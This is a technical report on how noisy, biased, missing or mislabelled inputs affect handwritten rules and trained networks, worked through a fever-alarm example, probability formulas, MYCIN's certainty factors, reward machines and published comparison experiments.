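# Robustness of rule-based and learned decision systems under noisy inputs

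## Rule-based and learned decision systems, and what noise does to them

A decision system takes in measurements or other data and returns a choice, such as whether to raise an alarm, apply a car's brakes or grant a loan. The two main kinds are rule-based and learned. In a rule-based system, people write explicit conditions, such as thresholds, if-then rules or point scores. In a learned system, a training procedure fits the decision function to examples. This function is now usually a neural network, which combines many weighted sums. The inputs to both kinds contain errors, since thermometer readings fluctuate, sensors freeze and clerks leave fields blank. Many people think that rules are exact and repeatable but break down on noisy inputs, while networks tolerate noise but give approximate and less repeatable answers. Whether this is right depends largely on what "noisy", "repeatable"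 and "tolerate" mean, and people use each word in several senses.

### A fever alarm, built twice

Consider a hospital monitor that should raise an alarm when a patient has a fever, defined here as a body temperature of 38.0 °C or more. The thermometer adds a random error to every reading, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. If the errors are normally distributed, about two in three readings fall within 0.2 °C of the true temperature.

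The rule-based version is a single line that sounds the alarm if the reading is 38.0 or higher. Anyone can predict its behaviour without running it. Larger rule sets keep some of this predictability because, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, a person can step through the program one rule at a time and follow the value of every variable.

The smallest possible network for the same job has one unit. It multiplies the reading $T$ by a weight $w$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the sum through an S-shaped function:

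$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wT + b)}}$$

The output $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds when $p$ reaches 0.5. Training sets $w$ and $b$, starting from random values and working through the records of patients whose fever status a doctor has confirmed. For each record, it computes $p$, compares it with the doctor's answer, and shifts $w$ and $b$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many passes, the values settle. In this sense, *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes networks as programs that emerge from data.

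Suppose training ends at $w = 10$ and $b = -380$. Then $p$ is 0.27 at a reading of 37.9, 0.50 at 38.0 and 0.73 at 38.1. The network sounds the alarm from 38.0 upwards, exactly like the rule, so any thermometer error that flips the rule's decision also flips the network's. So using a weighted sum does not by itself make a system tolerant to noise. A more realistic network takes many inputs, such as heart rate, breathing rate and the last ten temperatures, and combines them in layers of units, so an error in one reading may have little effect. A rule can also use ten readings, but a programmer has to devise it.

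### Who wrote the function, and what form it has

Comparisons of rules and networks tend to conflate how the decision function was produced (by a person or by a training procedure) with its form (thresholds and branches or weighted sums). Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, make a similar distinction between the task a system performs (learning or reasoning) and the representation it uses, and they treat the two as independent. One of their examples is decision-tree learning, which takes in data and produces a symbolic structure.

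A decision tree is a series of threshold tests. An algorithm that fits one to the ward's records might return "if the reading is at least 37.9 and the heart rate at least 95, sound the alarm". Although this looks like a rule a doctor wrote, the algorithm chose both numbers using readings that already contained the thermometer's error.

| | Thresholds and branches | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | The alarm at 38.0 °C | A risk score with weights that a clinician chose |
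| A training procedure produced it | A decision tree fitted to ward records | A neural network |

A rule-based system, in the plain sense of the term, is one that people wrote, so a fitted tree is a learned system even though it has a rule-like form. If a researcher fits a tree and a network to the same records and the network handles noise better, the form of the function is a plausible reason. If the researcher instead compares a clinician's threshold with a network, the two systems differ in both form and origin, and the network's training on noisy records could explain the result just as well. A finding about fitted trees therefore needs further argument before it applies to handwritten rules.

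### Kinds of bad input

In everyday use, "noise" covers almost anything wrong with a reading, but engineers who diagnose sensors use the word more narrowly. *Failure Detection in Sensors via Variational Autoencoders and Image-Based Feature Representation* (Moreno Haro, Oliveira-Filho and colleagues, 2025) writes the true signal at time $t$ as $r(t)$ and gives each sensor failure its own formula. The table below adapts its list of failures to the fever alarm and adds spurious entries, which do not come from a faulty sensor.

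| Kind of bad input | What arrives | Effect on the alarm at 38.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | $r(t) + \epsilon$, with a fresh $\epsilon$ each time | Patients near 38.0 °C trigger it on some readings and not on others |
| Constant bias | $r(t) + \theta_0$ | A thermometer that reads 0.3 °C high moves the effective threshold to 37.7 °C |
| Stuck sensor | The same constant $C$ | A thermometer frozen at 36.8 °C never triggers it |
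| Spike | $r(t)$ plus a brief jump of size $A$ | One reading of 44 °C triggers it for a healthy patient |
| Saturation | $r(t)$, cut off at the sensor's limit | A thermometer that tops out at 37.5 °C never triggers it |
| Missing value | Nothing | Depends on what the programmer provided for |
| Spurious entry | A value that belongs to something else | A nurse types 98.6, a normal temperature in Fahrenheit, and triggers it |

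*A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* adds another failure, drift, which is an offset that changes continuously over time. The survey defines each failure by the values at the sensor's output, regardless of its cause. That suits this report because a decision system receives only those values.

Remedies for one kind of bad input often do nothing for another. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error, from 0.2 to 0.1 °C, but does not reduce a bias of 0.3 °C. A handwritten check that rejects anything outside 30 to 43 °C catches the Fahrenheit entry and the spike, but not the frozen 36.8. Both rule-based and learned systems need a way to handle missing values, chosen in advance. In most programming languages, comparing "not a number" with 38.0 to see which is larger returns false, so the simple rule would not raise an alert for a patient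 whose thermometer has fallen off. A weighted sum cannot be computed when a term is missing, and if an engineer replaces a missing temperature with zero, the system treats the patient's temperature as 0 °C.

Moreno Haro and colleagues count a sensor as healthy when its noise is small compared with the largest value of the signal. The fever thermometer easily meets this criterion, since 0.2 °C is about half a percent of 38 °C. For a decision, though, the noise should be compared with the margin, the distance between the input and the point at which the decision changes. A patient at 37.9 °C has a margin of 0.1 °C, half the standard deviation of the error, so about three readings in ten will be false alarms. At 36.8 °C, the same thermometer gives practically no false alarms.

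*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, distinguishes natural perturbations from adversarial ones, which someone selects to change the output. Random error pushes an input in the most damaging direction only by chance, whereas an attacker looks for that direction. A network can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when an attacker computes a tiny change to its input.

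### Errors in the training answers

Label noise is error in the answers used for training. Suppose the ward's thermometer were perfect but the doctor had marked one patient in ten wrongly. The handwritten rule would be unaffected, because no marked records went into it. A tree or network fitted to those records might put its boundary in the wrong place. Label noise can do no further harm once the alarm is in use, because the alarm then receives only readings. "Copes with noisy data" can therefore mean either learning a good function from partly wrong answers or deciding well from partly wrong readings.

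Konda's *A Comparative Evaluation Of Symbolic Learning Methods and Neural Learning Methods* compared neural networks with fitted decision trees before and after adding 10% noise to the class labels. The inputs stayed clean, so the results are not evidence about noisy inputs. On a chess dataset, the network's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 86.8%, and that of ID3, an early tree-fitting algorithm, fell from 99.6% to 81.2%. A later algorithm that prunes unreliable branches off its trees fell from 99.4% to 89.0%. The noise was apparently added before the data was split into training and test sets. If so, about a tenth of the test labels were wrong too, and even a flawless classifier would have scored only about 90%. The pruned tree would then have been close to the highest achievable score, and the unpruned tree would have scored lower because it had fitted the wrong labels too closely.

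In *Bayesian-Symbolic Integration for Uncertainty-Aware Parking Prediction* (2026), the researchers perturbed inputs and labels together. They found that their symbolic model was relatively robust, contrary to the common view, and that their combinations of rules and networks were more robust still. Because they added both kinds of noise at once, the results don't show which kind the symbolic model withstood.

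### Accuracy, precision, repeatability and robustness

Measurement science carefully defines several of the words used in the common view. ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a result and the true value, and divides it into trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness of the average of many results to the true value; a method with poor trueness has a bias. Precision is the closeness of independent results to one another under stated conditions, regardless of how close they are to the true value. A thermometer that gives 38.31, 38.30 and 38.29 °C for a patient at 38.0 °C is very precise but biased by 0.3 °C. The fever alarm's thermometer, by contrast, has good trueness and modest precision.

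Repeatability is precision under conditions kept as constant as possible: the same method, item, operator, equipment and place, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision across different laboratories, operators and equipment. ISO limits the standard to results on a continuous scale, so it does not cover yes-or-no alarms, and the terms apply to decisions only by analogy. A decision system is repeatable if it gives the same output when the same case comes up again under the same conditions. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, and clean accuracy is that share on uncorrupted inputs. Machine-learning papers also use "precision" for the share of alarms that are justified, which medicine calls the positive predictive value.

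However, "the same case" could mean the same reading or the same patient. If a technician feeds the stored reading 38.1 into the rule repeatedly, the alarm sounds every time. If a nurse measures the patient again, the new reading may be 37.9, and the alarm stays off. ISO notes in its introduction that the gap between a result and a specified value may lie within the random error, in which case it does not establish a real difference. A single reading of 38.1 from this thermometer therefore does not establish a fever, even if the rule that processes it is exact.

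A network with fixed weights is also a fixed function, and the one-unit alarm returns $p = 0.73$ for 38.1 every time. Doubts about the repeatability of learned systems come largely from language models, which generate text by sampling one word or word fragment after another. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that repeated runs can still differ in wording and task accuracy at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove this randomness. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that hardware, the grouping of requests into batches, and numerical libraries all contribute. Neither paper gives a reason to expect the same variation from a small network on a single chip.

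Retraining variation is disagreement between models trained with the same recipe in separate runs. Two fever networks with different random starting weights might learn boundaries at 37.96 and 38.03 °C. A reading of 38.00 °C then triggers the first but not the second, even though each network always gives the same output for the same reading. Handwritten rules can vary in a similar way, since two clinicians may well choose different thresholds.

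Robustness is how little the quality of decisions falls when inputs are corrupted in a specified way. The corruption has to be specified because the result of any robustness analysis depends on what counts as "small" and what counts as a "perturbation", as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) stresses. In medicine alone, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) sorted 274 publications in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight concepts of robustness, with separate concepts for input perturbations, missing data, label noise, variation in training and adversarial attacks. Robustness also needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a useless alarm that never sounds is perfectly robust to every bad input in the table above. The symbolic parking model had a lower baseline than the models it was compared with, so its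 small losses under noise are weaker evidence in its favour than they seem.

### The common claim and its sources

Researchers have long contrasted brittle rules with noise-tolerant networks. *Hybrid system architecture for reasoning in noisy domains* (Melvin and Spracklen, 1992) already called it well known that networks can reason on noisy or incomplete data, while conventional expert systems are better at explaining their answers. *Learning explanatory rules from noisy data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018) states that deep learning systems "are robust to noisy data" while symbolic systems "struggle with noisy data". *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) repeats the trade-off for legal reasoning, where symbolic systems offer logical precision and networks handle language flexibly.

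*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) uses a language model to handle perception and ambiguity, and rules for whatever a system must guarantee or explain. It also reports that in some measurements the language model alone did as well as the combination, or better.

Much of this literature covers a narrower subject than the claim people take from it. Evans and Grefenstette compare two ways of learning from examples, and their "symbolic systems" are programs that search for rules to fit the data. A wrong example can derail such a search, but it doesn't affect a threshold that a clinician wrote down. Other sources are about matching words. In *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), the rule "if the motor is hot, shut the motor down" fails to fire on the statement that the motor is running hot, because the text does not match exactly. According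 to *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020), networks avoid this by comparing learned numerical representations instead of literal symbols. A numerical threshold doesn't have this matching problem, because it returns an answer for every number, and a small error in the number matters only near the boundary. Van Harmelen and ten Teije list "brittle" among the limitations of both families, symbolic systems because noisy data make them unstable and learned systems because adversarial changes fool them.

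Testing the claim takes several kinds of evidence. Mathematical analysis can show exactly how often errors from an assumed distribution flip a decision, and a formal proof can show that no error up to a stated size flips it, but neither covers errors outside its assumptions. Controlled experiments can show which system loses more accuracy on the same corrupted inputs, and repeated runs can show how consistent a system's outputs are. Closed-loop simulation, in which each decision changes the situation the system faces next, can show whether mistakes die out or build up. Records of deployed systems can show which bad inputs occur in practice and what harm followed, but they seldom show how the other kind of system would have performed in the same place.

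## What mathematics says about noise passing through rules and networks

For a random error of known size, one calculation gives the error rate of both a threshold rule and a simple network.

### One threshold

Take a patient whose true temperature $T$ is at or above the alarm's threshold $c = 38.0$ °C. The thermometer shows $T + \epsilon$, with the same normally distributed error as before ($\sigma = 0.2$ °C). The alarm misses the fever when $T + \epsilon$ is less than $c$, which happens when the error is below $-(T - c)$. The distance $T - c$ is the margin $m$. Dividing by $\sigma$ turns the error into a standard normal variable, so

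$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the standard normal distribution below $z$. At a true 38.1 °C the margin is half a standard deviation, and the alarm misses the fever 31% of the time. At 38.4 °C the margin is two standard deviations and the figure is 2.3%. For a patient below the threshold, the same formula gives the chance of a false alarm.

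This formula applies no matter who chose the threshold. Whether a threshold rule is brittle depends on how many cases lie within one or two standard deviations of the boundary, so the same rule could do well in one ward and badly in another with many borderline patients.

### Five readings

Suppose a nurse takes five readings of the same patient, with independent errors. A programmer could combine the readings in several ways, and most people would call each one a rule.

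| The alarm sounds if | Missed fevers at a true 38.1 °C | False alarms at a true 37.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| a single reading reaches 38.0 | 31% | 6.7% |
| all five readings reach 38.0 | 84% | 0.0001% |
| at least three of the five reach 38.0 | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| the average of the five reaches 38.0 | 13% | 0.04% |
| any one of the five reaches 38.0 | 0.3% | 29% |

Each reading of the patient at 38.1 °C reaches the threshold with probability 0.69, so all five reach it with probability $0.69^5$, or 16%. The average does best among the balanced options because its standard deviation is $0.2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.09 °C.

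The all-five rule performs poorly partly because requiring agreement makes it stricter, and nobody has lowered the threshold to compensate. With the threshold lowered to 37.8 °C, it would miss 29% of the fevers and raise false alarms 0.3% of the time. The majority vote has the same false-alarm rate but misses only 17.5%, so lowering the threshold would close most but not all of the gap.

All of these combinations can also be built as networks. A single unit with five inputs, each weighted 0.2, computes the average. For the majority vote, five very steep units each test one reading, and a sixth adds their outputs and compares the total with 2.5. Each network makes the same errors as its handwritten version, whereas two handwritten rules from the table can differ in error by a factor of several hundred. The form of the combination therefore matters far more for noise tolerance than whether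 it is called a rule or a network.

The best form of the rule also depends on the kind of error. If the same random error shifts all five readings, every row of the table matches the figures for a single reading. If four readings are 36.8 and a spike makes the fifth 44, the average is 38.24 and sets off the alarm, but the majority vote does not.

### Steep and shallow networks

For a network in general, the useful quantity is the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, the list of rates at which the output $f$ changes with each input. A small error vector $\epsilon$ changes the output by approximately $\nabla f(x) \cdot \epsilon$. If the input errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, then to first order

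$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x + \epsilon)] \approx \sigma^2 \, \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

The output variance is thus the input variance times the squared length of the gradient, so a steep network amplifies noise. The slopes of successive layers multiply, so three layers that each double small differences together multiply them by eight.

For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights and the formula is exact. Five weights of 0.2 have a squared length of 0.2, which cuts the variance to a fifth of a single reading's. The weights 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0 also add up to 1, so they would give the same sum if all five readings were perfect. But their squared length is 13, and at a true 38.1 °C the alarm would miss the fever 44% of the time, more often than with a single reading. Training on perfect readings doesn't favour either set of weights, but noise in the training inputs favours the equal weights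 because it penalises the steeper function.

Steepness alone does not produce wrong decisions, though. If an engineer multiplies a unit's weights and its constant by ten, the noise in the weighted sum grows tenfold and so does its distance from the decision point. The probability $p$ swings more wildly, but the alarm flips exactly as often as before. Writing $g$ for the quantity whose sign decides the outcome, the chance of a flip is approximately

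$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|g(x)|}{\sigma \, \lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}\right)$$

With one input, this reduces to the threshold formula. The approximation holds only where the function is nearly linear over the range of the noise. It describes random errors, so the worst possible error needs a proven bound instead.

A handwritten threshold is an extreme case. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 38.0, where the output jumps.

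### A crisp rule averaged over its input error

There is a closer link between thresholds and the S-shaped units of a classical network. Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, starts from the crisp rule $x > a$ and asks how likely it is to hold when $x$ is only a measurement. He represents the uncertainty about the true value $y$ by a bell curve around the reading, with standard deviation $\Delta x$. The rule holds for the part of the curve above $a$, and the area of that part is

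$$S(x) = \int_a^{\infty} G(y - x; \Delta x)\, dy = \Phi\left(\frac{x - a}{\Delta x}\right)$$

As the reading rises from far below $a$ to far above it, $S$ climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. This is nearly the logistic function that most classical networks use. With the right slope the two agree to within 1%:

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.7 (x - a)/\Delta x}}$$

(The paper prints the slope as $1.7\,\Delta x$, which is equal at $\Delta x = 1$, the value for which it states the accuracy.) The fever network from the previous section had a weight of 10, which is 1.7 divided by 0.17, so it is almost exactly the handwritten rule averaged over a thermometer error of 0.17 °C. Other error distributions give similar curves. If every error within a fixed range is equally likely, the curve is a straight ramp between two flat parts.

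The averaging makes it possible to tune crisp rules by gradient methods. Without it, the number of mistakes changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so these methods have no useful slope to follow. *A new methodology of extraction, optimization and application of crisp and fuzzy logical rules* (Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, 2001) had already assumed Gaussian measurement error for this purpose.

With several inputs, the result depends on how the rule joins its conditions. If the rule requires all the conditions to hold and their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. In Duch's example, a five-condition rule for scoring a personality questionnaire, two measured values lie near the edge of their permitted ranges. Their probabilities of being within range are 56.4% and 66.7%, so the whole rule has only a 38% probability of holding. An ordinary network unit uses a weighted sum instead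 of multiplying, which corresponds to rules such as "at least three of these five symptoms". A weighted sum of many uncertain inputs has a roughly bell-shaped error whatever the individual errors look like, so averaging over it gives an S-curve again. A multi-layer network can then be read as a hierarchy of such counting rules applied to uncertain data.

This only partly removes the contrast between rules and networks. For a single threshold with symmetrical error, averaging changes no decisions, because $S(x)$ reaches 0.5 exactly where $x$ reaches $a$, but it does show the user when a case is close. Decisions can change when a rule combines conditions. If two measurements each lie half a standard deviation above their thresholds, they satisfy the crisp rule "both must be high", but the averaged version gives $0.69^2$, or 0.48, which is just below the 0.5 needed for a yes.

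Another difference is that the sensor's error determines the slope in Duch's derivation, while in a trained network the slope is whatever best fits the training answers. If the ward's training records contained perfect temperatures, a steeper curve would always fit them better, so the weight would keep growing and the unit would turn into the crisp rule. An S-shaped curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can handle noise.

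The derivation also ignores how common fevers are. At a reading of 38.1 it gives a 69% chance of a true fever. If true temperatures in the ward follow a normal distribution with a mean of 37.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, however, most patients near the boundary are slightly below it, and the chance falls to 39%. A fever then becomes more likely than not only above a reading of 38.16. A unit trained on the ward's noisy readings and correct diagnoses would tend to learn this shift from the data, whereas a clinician would have to work it out.

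Duch warns that multiplying probabilities gives too small a result when the measurements are strongly dependent, and that adding up the results of overlapping rules can give quite different answers from a simulation that samples the errors directly.

Duch's own applications show small gains. Rules that a tree-fitting program extracted from about 1,600 questionnaires per sex agreed with psychologists' diagnoses in 93% of cases, and assuming an input error of about 1% of the range added roughly one percentage point. For another program's rules, agreement rose from 95% to 97.5%. Two human experts usually agree on fewer than 80% of such cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is better diagnosis. In a leukaemia dataset, a single threshold on one gene's activity misclassified 3 of 34 test samples, and no assumption about input error reduced that number. With ten genes and a different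 classifier, one sample was still misclassified. Duch made 1,000 noisy copies of it, and all got the same wrong answer because the sample was far from the decision boundary, and averaging over noise helps only near a boundary.

### Rules that run on probabilities

The input to a rule is often a detector's yes-or-no result rather than a measurement, and the frequency of the event then matters even more. Suppose 5% of patients have an infection, and a test detects 90% of infections (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of uninfected patients (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 50 are infected, and 45 of them test positive. Of the 950 uninfected patients, 95 also test positive. So only 45 of the 140 positive results, or 32%, are correct. A rule that reads "if the test is positive, the patient is infected" would be wrong for about two thirds of the patients who test positive, even though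 the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same figure in a form that leads back to networks. A positive result is nine times as likely with an infection as without one, and this factor of 9 is the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds, which go from 5:95 to 45:95. A second positive result from an independent test would multiply them by 9 again and raise the probability to 81%. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

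$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \ln \lambda_1 + \ln \lambda_2$$

The logistic function converts the log-odds back into a probability. A single network unit can therefore do the whole calculation, with the log-likelihood ratios as its weighted inputs and the log prior odds as its constant.

Reward machines are a current example of rules that work this way. A reward machine is a small set of states, joined by rules, that tracks a software agent's progress through a task. In one standard test, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office, and the machine moves to the state "has coffee" when the agent reaches a coffee machine. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines assumed perfect detection of such events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its worked example,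 2 of the 108 squares on a grid have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. When the sensor fires, the probability of coffee is only 65%, so the reward machine assigns a probability of 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to its starting state. At each later step, it calculates the probability of every possible combination of events and uses these probabilities and the rules to update the probability of each state. A neural network chooses the agent's moves based on the agent's position and the state probabilities.

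The machine's rules are also learned from noisy records, by a program that searches for logical rules and may leave doubtful examples unexplained. Parac and colleagues compared this probabilistic method with one that learns rules of the same form but treats each detection as certain. Without noise, both solved all three grid tasks. When detections of a task's first event had only a 90% or 80% probability of being true, the non-probabilistic method performed worse and failed to converge on the hardest task. The probabilistic method performed worse only on that task, at 80%. Since both methods learn rules of the same form, this is good evidence that treating noisy facts as certain makes such rules fail.

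The comparison with a recurrent network, which has a learned memory instead of a reward machine, is less informative. The network did not reliably solve any of the three grid tasks, with or without noise, so its failure reflects the difficulty of learning a sequence of steps and doesn't show that networks handle noise badly.

A programmer could avoid the probability calculations by counting an event as real whenever its probability exceeds a cut-off, but would then have to choose a suitable cut-off, which the method with probabilities doesn't need. With all the task's sensors noisy at 80%, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well. A cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection, and the agent learned nothing.

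A rule that describes a task correctly can still be a poor choice for noisy inputs. In the coffee task with all sensors noisy, the learned machine also outperformed a handcrafted one that described the task perfectly. The handcrafted machine let the agent finish in a single step if it detected coffee and office together. With noisy sensors, there was a small probability of a false finish at every step, and these probabilities added up over a long episode. The learned machine made a false finish slower to reach.

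These results depend on the agent knowing its sensors' error rates. When the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, whose errors were less regular, even the handcrafted machine with full probability tracking fell short of the best performance. The agent also treats repeated detections as independent evidence. In one example, it stands still on the coffee square and receives the same detection three times, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their tests.

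### MYCIN's certainty factors

Rule-based systems had the same independence problem in the 1970s. MYCIN was a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. Its developers found that doctors' rules rarely held with certainty, so they gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, calls this the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Two positive factors $x$ and $y$ combine to $x + y - xy$, so two factors of 0.8 give 0.96.

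Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (written in the 1980s and posted online later), showed what these numbers could mean in terms of probability. One interpretation is $(\lambda - 1)/(\lambda + 1)$, where $\lambda$ is the likelihood ratio. The infection test above, with $\lambda = 9$, then has a certainty factor of 0.8, although a positive result leaves the probability of infection at 32%. The two numbers differ because the factor measures a change in belief, not the belief itself. Under this interpretation, two positive tests give 0.976, close to MYCIN's 0.96. Heckerman also proved that the scheme's requirements imply conditional independence, which means that among patients with the infection, and likewise among those without it, one piece of evidence must not change the probability of another. Two symptoms with a common cause usually violate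 this condition.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a flaw in how the program combined evidence. An early version subtracted the total evidence against a hypothesis from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules might together reach 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. Because many of MYCIN's rules ignored anything below 0.2, the hypothesis effectively disappeared. One wrong laboratory result could therefore have outweighed nine right ones. In about 1977 the developers adopted a formula that divides the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

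How people wrote the rules also mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* notes that "if A or B or C, then D" gave a different answer from three separate rules with the same content. With a certainty factor of 0.5 for each rule and all three conditions certain, the single rule gives 0.5 and the three separate rules give 0.875. The developers kept the scheme because the program's decisions were good despite such flaws. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which resemble the certainty-factor model but follow probability theory.

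By then the resemblance between rule systems and neural networks was also clear. Fu (2013), in *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty*, another old paper with a recent posting date, matches rules to connections, rule strengths to weights, and MYCIN's cut-off at 0.2 to a unit's threshold. Fu used this to apply backpropagation, the standard training method for networks, to a set of 50 rules for diagnosing jaundice. He gave each input two nodes, one for the observed value and one for the actual value, so that training could trace a wrong diagnosis to either a bad rule or a bad input. The method could adjust a rule's strength or delete the rule, but it couldn't reliably change the rule's conditions, so the correspondence covers the numbers in a rule system but leaves out much of its logic.

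### Missing inputs

A missing result on the infection test differs from a negative one. A positive result raises the probability of infection from 5% to 32%, and a negative result lowers it to 0.6%. If the laboratory loses the sample, the probability stays at 5%. A system that adds log-likelihood ratios only has to leave that test's term out of the sum.

Many rule systems do not distinguish a negative result from a missing one. Heckerman points out that when MYCIN established that a rule's condition was false, it drew no conclusion from that rule, so a negative result had the same effect as a missing one. Reward machines instead treat every event that the sensors do not report as absent, so a disconnected sensor looks like one that has detected nothing. If no rule applies, the machine stays in its current state, but missing data can also make a rule fire. For example, one rule in the coffee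 task requires coffee and the absence of a forbidden square, and a dead sensor for forbidden squares would always satisfy the second condition.

Two rules that give the same result for every number can differ when the input is not a number. One such pair is "if the reading is at least 38.0, sound the alarm; otherwise stay silent" and "if the reading is below 38.0, stay silent; otherwise sound the alarm". Comparisons with "not a number" usually return false, so if the thermometer falls off and the reading is recorded that way, the first rule stays silent and the second sounds the alarm. A programmer who notices this difference can choose the safer default.

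A network can't do this, because its sum needs a number for every input. Suppose one of the five readings is missing for a patient at 38.1 °C and the network computes the average with fixed weights of 0.2. Filling the gap with zero gives an average of about 30.5 °C, so the alarm never sounds. A more plausible value, such as a normal temperature of 36.8 °C, raises the average to 37.84 °C, but the alarm still misses the fever 98% of the time. Using the mean of the other four readings reduces the misses to 16%. Handwritten rules can also fail when a reading is missing. If it counts as "not reached", the all-five rule can never fire, and the three-of-five vote misses the fever 36% of the time.

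The network can do as well as the four-reading average if it has a sixth input that is 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise. With a fill value of 36.8, a weight of 0.24 on this input corrects the sum exactly, and the misses fall back to 16%. The network can learn that weight only if its training records include missing readings. A programmer can write the same correction into a rule.

Both corrections assume that the reading is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's temperature. If feverish patients are more restless and pull off their thermometers more often, a missing reading is evidence of fever. A network with the extra input could learn this pattern from the ward's records, and a rule could include it if someone had noticed it.

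## Experiments that give both kinds of system the same corrupted inputs

When researchers compare rules with networks under noise, their choice to corrupt the training data, the test data or both can by itself determine which system performs better.

In the fever alarm example from the previous section, a network trained on perfect temperatures puts its boundary at 38.0 °C, the same as the clinician's rule. A network trained on noisy readings and correct diagnoses puts it at about 38.16 °C. The table gives the share of all patients for whom each boundary gives the wrong decision.

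| Boundary | Perfect readings in the test | Noisy readings in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 38.0 °C (the rule, and a network trained on perfect readings) | 0% | 2.0% |
| 38.16 °C (a network trained on noisy readings) | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The rule and the network perform equally well when only the test data is noisy, but the network makes about a quarter fewer errors than the rule when the training data is noisy too. If the ward then buys a perfect thermometer, the network trained on noisy readings does worse than the rule. Training and testing on the same noise suits a ward that will keep using the thermometers that produced its records, while training on clean data and testing on noisy data suits a system developed with carefully checked data that its users won't have.

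Ibias, Capała and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Noise Robustness through Abstractions and its Impact on Machine Learning*, ran all four combinations on five public datasets. They used the same small network throughout and changed only the form of its inputs. One version received raw numbers. In the others, thresholds first sorted each number into either two bins, divided at the cut that best separated the classes, or ten bins with equal numbers of cases. Binning acts as a layer of simple rules in front of the network, so a small error disappears unless it pushes a value across a cut. The noise was Gaussian, with a strength of up to 10% of each input's range.

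On the two largest datasets, accuracy changed least with two bins, regardless of which data were noisy. On the smaller datasets, the ranking of input formats depended on whether the noise was in the training data, the test data or both. For a set of radar measurements, accuracy changed least with ten bins when only the test data were noisy, but with raw numbers when both were. For a set of sonar signals, it changed least with ten bins when only the training data were noisy, and with raw numbers whenever the test data were noisy. Ibias and colleagues conclude that binning makes networks more robust. However, they measure robustness by the change in accuracy, so an input format that starts with lower accuracy can still score well.

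Developers usually train a decision tree on data about as noisy as the cases it will classify. *Improving the Performance Stability of Inductive Expert Systems Under Input Noise* (1995) compares this approach with an algorithm that starts from clean training data and a stated noise level, and adds the noise in a controlled way. For a patient at 38.1 °C, random noise produces a single reading that may fall on either side of a 38.0 °C threshold. A controlled version could instead count the patient as 69% above the threshold and 31% below it. The paper shows mathematically that both approaches divide up the cases in the same way on average, but that the controlled one varies less. In simulations on real and artificial data, the controlled approach was substantially more stable, especially at high noise levels. A developer who knows the sensor's error can therefore supply it directly, as Duch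 did for handwritten rules, instead of relying on noisy training records.

### Decision trees and early networks

Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991), in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, corrupted their training and test sets in the same ways and at the same rates. They compared trees fitted by ID3, the algorithm in Konda's chess test, with networks that had one hidden layer. Their version of ID3 stopped growing a branch when no further split made a statistically significant difference, which gave it some protection against fitting noise.

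To imitate recording errors, the researchers gave each input value a fixed probability of being replaced by another permitted value, and changed the correct answers at the same rate. The systems ranked in the same order when only the inputs were noisy, so the results apply to input noise, unlike Konda's.

| Dataset | Clean data | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | Network ahead | Network ahead |
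| Chess endgames | No significant difference | Network ahead |
| Hearing disorders | No significant difference | Tree ahead |
| Heart disease | Network ahead | Both decline at about the same rate |
| Letters to speech sounds | No significant difference | Both decline at about the same rate |

Shavlik and colleagues concluded that networks handled random noise slightly better. That conclusion rests largely on the chess endgames, the only dataset where adding noise put the network ahead. On the soybean data the network was already more accurate without noise, and on the hearing data the tree was more accurate. Networks also took about 150 times as long to train, and with one compact way of coding the answers, their accuracy on noisy data varied widely between random starts.

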